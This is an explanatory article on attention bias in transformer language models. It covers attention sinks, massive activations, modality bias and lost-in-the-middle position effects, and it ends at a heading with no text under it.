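# Attention biases in transformer models and methods for correcting them

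## What is an attention distribution, and when is it biased?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. The transformer's central operation, attention, builds the network's representation of each word partly from information in other words of the input. For every word, the network computes an attention distribution, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 and determine how much each word contributes. Ideally, the large numbers would go to the words that matter for the task, but often a word gets a large number because of its position or the type of input it belongs to. Researchers call this attention bias.

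### From text to attention weights

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A vision-language model also accepts images, and a separate encoder turns patches of each image into vectors of the same length, which join the sequence as additional tokens. Each token's vector changes as it passes through the network, and its value at a given depth is called the token's hidden state.

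The network is a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, which therefore equals the original vector plus every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

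The attention block derives three vectors from each hidden state by multiplying it with three trained matrices. The query belongs to the token that the block is updating. The key belongs to a token that might contribute to the update, and the value is what that token would contribute. The dot product of a query and a key (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add) gives a score, and the scores determine the mix of values:

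Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, d is the number of entries in one key, and M is a mask. The scores that enter the softmax are called attention logits. The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products by √d because they grow with the number of entries in the vectors. If the entries are independent with variance 1, a dot product over 64 entries typically has a size of about 8, and with logits that large, training can barely change the softmax's output.

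The mask M stops each token from drawing on later tokens, which would reveal the next token that the model is learning to predict. M adds minus infinity to the logit of every later token, which makes its attention weight zero because e to the power of minus infinity is zero. Under this causal mask, the first token can draw only on itself, the second on the first two, and so on, so the first token is the only one available to every position. BERT, an older transformer that appears in many studies of social bias, has no causal mask, so each of its tokens can draw on the whole sentence.

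A dot product doesn't record word order, so designers have to add it. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each token's embedding at the input. Llama models instead rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Either way, position can influence the attention weights independently of the tokens' content.

An attention block runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, weights and output. The original design had eight heads per block and 64 entries per key. Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is the sum of the heads' outputs after each is multiplied by its own output matrix. Even the small 2017 encoder, with six layers, computes 48 attention distributions for each token, so a study that reports "the model's attention" has averaged over many of them.

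### A worked example with four tokens

In this example, one head is updating "loudly" in the input "The dog barked loudly", which has one token per word. Here d is 4, so √d is 2. The dot products and values below are invented.

| Token | Dot product | Logit | e to the logit | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (3, 0) | (0.59, 0) |
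| barked | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.20) |
| loudly | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 | (1, 1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| Sum | | | 13.83 | 1.000 | | (0.66, 0.27) |

The head's output for "loudly" is the vector (0.66, 0.27), which an output matrix then maps back to the width of the residual stream. If the head were updating "dog" instead, the mask would remove "barked" and "loudly", and the two remaining weights would sum to 1.

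"The" takes more than half of the weight here and contributes nothing, because its value is zero. It still affects the result: the weights must sum to 1, so whatever "The" takes, the other three lose. (Whether a weight shows what a model used is a dispute of its own.)

### Relevance and its absence

Attention bias is a systematic tilt of attention weights that does not follow the tokens' relevance to the task. The tilt has to recur across inputs with different content, so a single odd row of weights does not qualify. Uneven weights alone are not a bias either, since a model answering "Who barked?" ought to give "dog" more weight than "The".

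This definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the right weights. An annotator can mark which document contains the answer to a question, but can't tell whether that document should receive 0.4 or 0.6 of the weight, let alone in a particular head. Ordinary training doesn't provide target weights either, because it scores only the predicted tokens. Researchers therefore assume that an observed weight has one part due to relevance and another due to bias, and estimate the biased part by varying the content and measuring how much weight each position receives.

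Researchers do not agree on how the parts combine. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) model the attention a document receives as the sum of relevance, position bias and noise. They put the same meaningless dummy document at each position and subtract the attention it receives there from the attention the real document receives. Suppose a real document in the middle gets 0.030 and the dummy gets 0.010 there, while another real document at the front gets 0.050 and the dummy gets 0.045. The front document has the higher raw weight, but after subtraction the middle document ranks first, with 0.020 against 0.005.

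Hsieh and colleagues also tested the assumption on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, using 100 questions with 20 documents each. If one document drew more attention at position A than at position B, a second document did too in 83% of cases. If one document drew more attention than another at position A, it also did at position B in 72% of cases. Chance would give about 50%, so the assumption holds, but only roughly. The additive model and a log-linear one, in which the parts multiply, had rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.75, too close to favor either.

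Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, model observed attention as a position factor multiplied by an "oracle" attention that depends on content. They estimate the factor by averaging attention over many images, assuming that the effects of content average out, and then fit a smooth curve to the average. Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It's Due*, define attention bias as systematic distortion and write it as a sum, but then correct for it by dividing. This inconsistency may do little harm in practice, though it suggests that the field treats these formulas loosely.

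Photographs are not random arrangements, so averaging can count some real relevance as bias. This happens if, for example, the objects people ask about tend to be in the lower half of a picture. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026), which deals with prompts that contain several images, avoids this by rotating the images through all positions before averaging. This works for whole images or documents, but not for the patches of one picture, because reordering them would make a different picture.

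### What the tilt favours

Some attention biases depend on a token's position. Hsieh and colleagues found that documents at the beginning and end of a long prompt received more attention than those in the middle, even after random shuffling, and *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) still starts from this U-shaped pattern. Attention sinks are also positional biases. They are tokens, usually the first, that attract a large share of attention "regardless of semantic relevance" (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026). In images, Zhao and colleagues found that attention was biased toward later tokens, which represent the bottom of the picture.

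Other biases favour one type of input, or modality. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *When Language Overrules* that models given text together with images, video, audio or time series tend to give text more attention per token than the other input. This bias can overlap with position bias, and when the question comes after the image, a preference for text is hard to tell apart from a preference for recent tokens.

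Biases of the remaining kind favour words tied to a social group. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) studied BERT models trained to detect hate speech in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*. Such a model may label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful merely because it contains "Muslim" and "woman". Relevance is harder to define here because researchers often collect hateful posts by searching for keywords, which makes identity terms predictive of the label in the training data. Calling the attention weight on these terms a bias means judging their relevance by whether the sentence is actually hateful, rather than by how the words correlate with the training labels.

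All of these studies require access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Most of the evidence comes from models with about 1 to 30 billion parameters and may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Two measures: share and entropy

The simpler measure is the share of attention that a set of tokens receives. In the worked example, "The" makes up a quarter of the tokens and receives a share of 0.534, which is 2.1 times its share under an even split.

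Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to modalities, using two ratios. The Attention Efficiency Index divides a modality's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. If a prompt has 100 text tokens and 500 image tokens, and text receives 60% of the attention, then text makes up one sixth of the tokens and its index is 3.6. The Modality Dominance Index divides the average attention per text token by the average attention per image token. In this example it is (0.60/100) / (0.40/500), or 7.5.

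Whether attention looks biased can depend on which ratio is reported. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention on the input, while the average text token received about 33 times as much as the average image token. Both figures are correct, but the second suggests bias only if each image patch deserves as much attention as each token of the question, which is hard to defend for a patch of blank sky. Wu and colleagues describe the indices as diagnostic, not as causal measures of importance.

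Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, whichever tokens it favours. For weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

A row with all its weight on one token has entropy 0. A row with its weight spread evenly over four tokens has the maximum entropy for four tokens, ln 4, or 1.39. For "loudly" in the example, the terms are 0.335, 0.320, 0.320 and 0.190, for a total entropy of 1.16. Multiplying the logits by a constant before the softmax changes the spread. A factor of 0.5 lowers the weight on "The" to 0.39 and raises the entropy to 1.33, while a factor of 2 raises the weight to 0.78 and lowers the entropy to 0.73.

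Low entropy does not by itself make an attention distribution biased. Swapping the weights of "barked" and "The" would leave the entropy at 1.16 but arguably improve the row. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2023) found this with classifiers for sexist tweets. The setting selected for fairness, subject to a limit on lost performance, spread attention more widely in BERT but concentrated it in RoBERTa, a closely related model.

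Published entropies also need care because papers compute them differently. Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over all heads in a layer, then apply a second softmax before computing the entropy, and Zayed and colleagues do the same. The second softmax flattens the distribution. It raises the example's entropy from 1.16 to 1.37, and it would give a row with all its weight on one of four tokens an entropy of 1.27, where the plain formula gives 0. Averaging over heads also hides how concentrated each head is. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, the averaged row is split evenly between those two tokens.

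### Training terms, and two meanings of "alignment"

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To fit the model to human preferences, they collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) describes how a reward model learns from such pairs to give the preferred response the higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) adds that the usual objective penalizes moving far from the starting model, and that any learned reward remains an imperfect stand-in for what people want.

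Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. When a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, it can also supply the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for that case, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt.

Papers on vision-language models use "alignment" both for fitting a model to preferences and for matching image representations to text representations, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" produce compatible vectors. The abstract of *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) uses both senses. It attributes hallucination to misalignment between modalities and proposes an alignment algorithm that trains on human comparisons. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding* (2025) uses separate terms,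 "modality and instruction alignment" and "preference alignment". In the sections that follow, "alignment training" means fitting a model to preferences or to a reward.

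## Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

Researchers noticed the preference for the first token because of a memory problem. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the store keeps growing during a long conversation. One way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama 2 13B and a 65,000-token book. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average prediction loss, or roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would be as hard to predict. Perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in the store, and 5.40 with the first four tokens of the book plus the latest 1,020.

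The opening words of a book probably matter little to a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. The model needed tokens at the start, but which tokens they were made little difference.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" measured how much attention the last token gives the first in each layer of Llama 2 7B, using 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Outside the bottom two layers, the first token often received more than half of the last token's attention, whereas an even split would give every token about 0.0002. The paper calls such tokens attention sinks. This measurement covers only the last token of each sequence, but attention maps for shorter texts showed the same pattern, including in Llama 2 70B. BERT, which has no causal mask, gives high weight to its separator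 token instead, and vision transformers have similar spikes on background patches.

This explains the collapse. If the first token holds 0.6 of the attention weight and is then removed from the key-value cache, the softmax multiplies every remaining weight by 2.5. This happens in almost every head at once, so the later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training.

Xiao and colleagues trace the sinks to the softmax. Its weights must sum to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. The first token is a convenient place for it because every later token can attend to it. They tested this by training two 160-million-parameter models, one of them with an extra trainable token at the start of every sample. That model concentrated its spare attention on the extra token, and keeping this one token was enough for stable generation. The ordinary model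 needed at least two of its first tokens to reach its best perplexity, although the difference was small (18.49 with one token, 18.05 with two).

### Counting sinks

A picture of an attention map doesn't allow comparisons between models with hundreds of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, therefore average the weight that a head puts on the first token:

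α = (A₁,₁ + A₂,₁ + … + A_T,₁) / T

Here Aᵢ,₁ is the weight that token i gives to the first token, and T is the number of tokens. A head has a sink if α exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of heads with one. With 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an α of about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times that. Gu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. Rates from different papers are only loosely comparable, because the rate tends to fall as texts get longer and some papers compute it for each layer rather than for the whole model.

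By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink, as do 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in the older GPT-2 XL. Sinks depend little on the meaning of the input, since the rate was still 91% when Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B random tokens.

When the text is a single repeated token, the sink rate drops to 0% in the Llama models and Mistral 7B. These models encode position only through the relation between queries and keys, so identical tokens end up with identical hidden states and no position stands out. GPT-2 XL adds a position vector at the input, which keeps the first token distinct, and its sink rate stays at 62%. This was an early hint that different designs produce sinks in different ways.

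### Early in training, and like a bias on the keys

Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more pronounced. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that they emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in two Pythia models. Sinks thus form during pre-training, and fine-tuning a model for chat usually changes the sink rate little. Llama 2 7B goes from 92.5% to 92.9%, although Mistral 7B drops from 97.5% to 88.3%.

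Attention sinks aren't inevitable, though. Gu and colleagues' models overfitted and developed no sinks when trained on too little data, and a low learning rate delayed and weakened them. The training objective affects where sinks form. In models that could read the first five tokens in both directions, sinks appeared among all five.

In Llama 3 8B, the first token gets high logits because its key points in a direction close to that of the queries. Each logit depends on the dot product of a query and a key, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which on its own would lower the logit, but the cosine is large enough to make the logit far higher than those of other tokens. The first token's value vector is also short, so the token contributes little to the head's output despite its large attention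 weight.

Gu and colleagues compare this to a bias on the keys, a constant that enters the softmax whatever the text is. The effect on the head is easy to calculate. If the sink has weight a and a value of zero, the head's output is

output = (1 − a) × (output without the sink)

In the earlier example with "The dog barked loudly", "The" had a weight of 0.534 and a value of zero. Including it shrinks the head's output from (1.42, 0.58) to (0.66, 0.27), which is 0.466 times as large and points in the same direction. The weight on a sink therefore controls how much the head contributes. At a weight of 0.99, the head would contribute almost nothing.

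If the sum-to-1 rule creates the need for this control, dropping the rule should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so they can all be small at once. No sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### How the first token gets its fixed key

None of this explains how the first token gets nearly the same key whatever word it is. Sun and colleagues traced the process in Llama and Qwen models, in most detail in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks.

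Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so for this token the attention block reduces to a linear map that is the same for every prompt. In the early layers, this map moves the token's hidden state toward one direction, s. Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training. The early layers can also move the hidden states of full stops and line breaks later in a text toward s, because these tokens give much of their attention to themselves in those layers.

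The fourth block, which is the feed-forward block of the second layer, then amplifies whatever points along s. A feed-forward block in these models takes two linear readings of its input and multiplies them. For a few output channels, the two readings are nearly the same, so the product is nearly a square:

output in channel k ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

Here h is the normalized input and λₖ is a very large constant. A token that aligns twice as well with s gets four times the output, and a token that doesn't align gets almost none. All the affected channels share the same s, so they increase together in nearly fixed proportions. This produces massive activations, with sizes in the thousands.

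The values that later blocks add to these channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activations persist until block 62 cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

Before the hidden state enters any block, however, the model normalizes it by dividing it by its length and multiplying by √d, where d is now the number of entries in the hidden state. As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries, of which one is 1,000, another is 500 and the rest are about 1. Its length is about 1,120 and √4,096 is 64, so normalization turns the two large entries into 57 and 29 and shrinks the others to about 0.06, which removes almost everything that distinguished this token from other words. Because the large entries keep the same proportions, normalization produces nearly the same vector for any first token in any prompt.

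Each head multiplies this near-constant vector by its key matrix and gets a near-constant key. Sun and colleagues argue that in a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the head attends to the first token by default. In other heads, the queries lie about as close to ordinary keys, so attention depends on the tokens' content. This last step is less well supported than the earlier ones because they illustrate it with only one example head of each kind.

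### What happens when the design changes

To find out which parts of this chain sinks actually require, Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then trained it again with one design change at a time. Some of the results:

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
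| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squashing each entry separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each channel, computed from the current hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate on each head, same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
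| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

Experiments with normalization show that massive activations can shrink without sinks becoming much less common. Adding a second normalization, which limits how much any block can add to the hidden state, cut the largest activation by a factor of 7 but barely changed the sink rate. The model that squashes each entry separately can't produce the near-constant vector, because it never divides by the length of the whole vector, yet it had the most sinks of the four models. It still used the first token, through what Sun and colleagues call alternative strategies, which they don't specify.

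Gating tests the volume-control idea. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so it can turn the head down directly. When the model computed the gate from the token's current hidden state, sinks almost disappeared, at no cost in perplexity. A gate with the same setting for every input left them in place, and so did one that depended only on position (41.1%). The sink evidently does a job that varies with the text, and models stop using it for that job when they have a better tool. (Whether new models should have such gates is a question about architecture, which comes later.)

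The training-length runs are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues varied which positions counted toward the loss. As long as short contexts counted, the sink rate stayed between 42% and 46%, whether the maximum was 256 or 4,096 tokens. When only positions after the first 1,024 counted, it fell to 13.0%. Having fewer scored positions can't fully explain the drop, because extending the range to 5,120 tokens restored their number and the rate fell further, to 8.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads with short-range prediction, by letting them ignore distant tokens. That fits their observation that sink heads give their remaining attention mostly to nearby tokens. It is less clear why a model that always has at least 1,000 tokens of context would have so little need to ignore most of them.

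A model can also have massive activations with few sinks. In these runs, the largest activation grew tenfold while most sinks vanished.

Head size also matters. With 8 entries per key instead of 128, the sink rate was 4.1%, which fits the idea that a head needs enough entries per key to keep the sink's key distinct from the others. But perplexity also rose from 10.1 to 11.3, so this was a worse model overall, and worse models tended to have fewer sinks. Poor learning rates reduced the sink rate, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3%. Each setting has only one reported figure, so a difference like 44.7% against 46.0% means little, but the drop to 4.5% is large enough to matter.

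### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In a trained Llama 3 8B, they deleted only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The norm of that token's hidden state normally grows to about 100 times that of the others, but after the deletion it stayed within a factor of two. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to 0 throughout the network. They concluded that massive activations drive sinks.

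The two results are compatible because the first concerns a finished model, whose weights can't adjust. Training has fitted its query and key matrices to the near-constant vector, so removing that vector leaves the queries with nothing to match. In the normalization runs by Sun and colleagues, the weights could adjust during training, and sinks formed another way. The sinks in Llama 3 8B therefore depend on its massive activations, but transformers can form sinks without them.

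Even for Llama 3 8B, the edit doesn't show which property of the massive activations matters. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) point out that edits of this type change both the size and the direction of a hidden state, while an attention block receives only the normalized version. In the invented example above, halving both large entries would leave the bigger one at 56.9 after normalization instead of 57.1. The size of the large entries matters until they dominate the hidden state, and hardly at all after that. This is consistent with one of Sun and colleagues' runs without weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small), in which the largest activation rose to 12,275 and the sink rate fell to 33.8%.

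Size beyond that point does little for attention, but Chen and colleagues think training still produces such extreme values because of its gradients, which determine how to change each parameter. Training computes gradients by passing errors backward through the same attention weights that carried information forward, so when thousands of tokens give weight to the first one, their gradients add up there. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. Normalization divides a gradient by roughly the length of the hidden state, so a very long hidden state keeps this large gradient from spreading.

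One test of this idea added a small function to the value vectors that weakens gradients at tokens with short value vectors, such as sink tokens. In a model of 0.3 billion parameters, the excess gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the massive activations clearly shrank. A control version that changed only the gradients, not the forward computation, gave the same pattern. Sinks can therefore cause massive activations during training, even though the sinks depend on those activations in the finished model. This evidence comes from Llama-style models of at most 1 billion parameters.

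### GPT-2, Pythia and Llama build sinks differently

Most of the results so far concern Llama-style models. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) compared three designs by holding the three channels with the largest activations in each model at zero or at their median throughout the network.

| Model | Where massive activations appear | Weight on first token | Weight after the edit |
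|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (small) | Two layers before the sink | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia 410M | One layer before the sink | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | In the same layer as the sink | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Only Llama lost its sink, and the freed attention spread over many tokens instead of concentrating on another one. In GPT-2 and Pythia, massive activations appear before the sink, but the sink persists without them, so order alone is poor evidence of cause. The edit sharply raised prediction loss in all three models, from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1, while editing random channels raised it by at most 0.18. Because GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, a missing sink can't explain their higher loss, so massive activations must do something else in these models too. Li used only eight sequences for this test, but the drop in Llama's sink from 0.675 to 0.049 is very unlikely to be a sampling accident.

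In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that a circuit with three parts sustains the sink in GPT-2. First, GPT-2 adds a trained constant, the query bias, to every query. The logit between two tokens therefore includes the dot product of this bias with the key, which is the same for every query token. Second, GPT-2 adds a trained vector for each position at the input, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a few massive activations. Third, the key matrices map these activations onto the direction of the query bias, which raises the logit from every token to position 1.

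Across 300 short texts of prose, mathematics and code, later tokens in GPT-2 gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Setting the query biases to zero reduced this to 0.251. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced it to 0.017, while erasing the first word but keeping its position vector left it at 0.561. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends almost entirely on the first token's position rather than on the word there.

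One of these tests seems to conflict with Li's. Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the key weights that read channels 138, 378 and 447, and the sink weakened to 0.367. Li held the same three channels fixed and saw no weakening, possibly because this edit also changes the normalization, which zeroing key weights does not. With the large entries gone, the rest of the first token's vector is larger after normalization and may still match the query bias. Neither paper tests this explanation, so it is unclear how much GPT-2's sink depends on its massive activations.

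Other models lack some part of the GPT-2 circuit but still have sinks. Many have no query bias, some experimental models have no position encoding, and Sun and colleagues' model without feed-forward blocks had a sink rate of 73.9%. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that sinks form during training through whatever components are available. An edit that removes sinks from a trained Llama model will therefore probably fail on GPT-2. A change to the architecture may only cause sinks to form through a different mechanism, unless it removes the need for them.

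### A fault, or a way for a head to do nothing?

The evidence favours the view that sinks are useful. On this view, a head with nothing to add puts its weight on a token with a near-zero value, and the hidden state passes through almost unchanged. Researchers call this the no-op explanation, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next, are a good example. Li's measurements of GPT-2 show them leaving the first token when they have something to copy, which a broken head would not do. On ordinary text, the strongest sinks among them gave the first token between 0.79 and 0.97 of their weight. When Li gave the model a random string followed by the same string again, the induction heads stayed on the first token during the first copy and moved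 0.84 to 0.93 of their weight to the matching positions during the second.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest why heads that do nothing might help the whole network. Dozens of rounds of mixing between tokens could make all the hidden states alike. Sinks in the middle layers limit this mixing, and in Pythia 410M their strength varied with the prompt. This account is compatible with the no-op explanation, since a head that does nothing also mixes nothing, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational.

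The strongest objection is that sinks are a clumsy solution to a problem the softmax creates, since gated models predict text just as well with hardly any sinks. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite studies in which sinks reduced accuracy or wasted context. The massive activations that accompany sinks also widen the range of numbers that hardware has to represent. When Chen and colleagues stored the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model as 8-bit numbers on a single fixed scale, the model lost almost all its ability to retrieve facts from a 2,048-token text, while the version with smaller activations kept much of that ability. This problem comes from the massive activations, however, which designers can remove while keeping the sinks.

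Although a sink is an attention bias, it does not necessarily distort the output, because a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to it. The more immediate problem is that sinks make attention weights easy to misread. If a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token and 0.03 to a document in the middle of the prompt, the document looks neglected, but it has received 30% of the remaining 0.10, which is the only attention that could affect the output.

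## Why do models overlook the middle of a long input?

Attention sinks can make models seem to overlook a document in the middle of a prompt more than they do, but models also answer worse when the information they need is there. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this with 2,655 questions people had typed into Google. Each prompt held a question and 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of at most 100 tokens, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the most relevant passages a search system could find that didn't contain the answer. Liu and colleagues varied the answer passage's position in the list.

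Accuracy was usually highest when the answer passage came first or last and lowest when it was in between, which gives a U-shaped curve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the answer passage and 56.1% when it saw no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored below 56.1%, so it did worse than with no passages. A version of the model with a four times larger context window had almost the same curve.

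Liu and colleagues also tested a task that needs no reading comprehension, finding the value paired with a random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude 1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-30B-Instruct, an open-weight model, did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the question both before and after the list made the lookup nearly perfect, presumably because the causal mask prevents the list's tokens from drawing on a question that comes after them. Repeating the question barely changed how accuracy varied with position when models had to answer from documents.

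### How much of the problem remains

These models are long obsolete. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents, five positions for the answer and 500 questions per language. The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions for some of the models they tested. None of these results used extended reasoning.

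| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the larger models barely have this problem. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between the best and worst of five positions may be mostly noise. The 6-point gaps in Arabic are harder to explain that way. Li and colleagues also report that models which reason at length before answering are almost unaffected, though they use much more computation.

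Large models still show position effects, though. When Li and colleagues moved the correct option of multiple-choice questions from A to D, GPT-5.2's accuracy on Chinese questions varied by 20.8 points, even with a prompt to think step by step.

Twenty documents is a short input by current standards, and the curve can look different for long ones. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with information in the middle than at the start. *Mixing Matters* (2026), whose results are exploratory, compared families of models that differ in how they move information between tokens. All of them had an advantage at the end of the input, but only some had one at the beginning, and changing the layout of the prompt could alter the curve as much as changing the model family.

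Position bias may also matter less in practice than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding by Cuconasu and others that position matters little in realistic retrieval, where a bad position reduces the influence of misleading passages as much as that of helpful ones.

### Three possible causes

The causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output. In "The dog barked loudly", information from "The" can reach "loudly" in two layers through any of the four words, while information from "barked" can only go through "barked" or "loudly". Each additional layer multiplies the difference. Alone, this effect would give the beginning of the input an advantage that grows with depth, and give the end none. Models without the mask should also be less affected by position. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in encoder-decoder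 models, which read the input without a causal mask. Position made relatively little difference to these models, although the U-shape appeared once inputs were longer than those in training.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), used in Llama and many other models, would instead favour the end of the input. It rotates pairs of entries in each query and key, with different pairs turning at different speeds. When two tokens are close together, the rotations nearly agree, and a matching query and key keep a large dot product. When the tokens are far apart, the pairs have turned by very different angles, so their contributions partly cancel. This decay with distance would give an advantage to recent text but not to the beginning, and weakening the decay should shrink that advantage. RoPE can't be the only source of the U-shape, because MPT-30B-Instruct had one without it. That model uses ALiBi, which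 lowers each logit in proportion to distance, so a general penalty on distance could still be a cause.

A third possibility is that models learn the bias from their training text, where the latest words are usually the best guide to the next one and the opening often states the topic. If so, training the same architecture differently should change how its accuracy varies with position. *LongCrafter* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on synthetic questions about long texts, then had them locate one relevant document among 20. Their accuracy was nearly perfect at every position. Models fine-tuned on other training sets became less accurate as the document moved later, falling to about 71% for one Llama model and 40% for one Qwen model. Those models had also been fine-tuned for long contexts, so the choice of examples evidently matters a great deal.

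The position of relevant text in training data also affects search models. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compares versions of the same model trained with relevant text in different places. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a search model built on ModernBERT-large scored 0.660 after training with evidence at the beginning of passages and 0.229 after training with evidence at the end.

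Fine-tuning for chat is unlikely to be the cause, however. Liu and colleagues also found the U-shape in base models, so if the bias is learned, it probably comes from pre-training.

### A U-shape before any training

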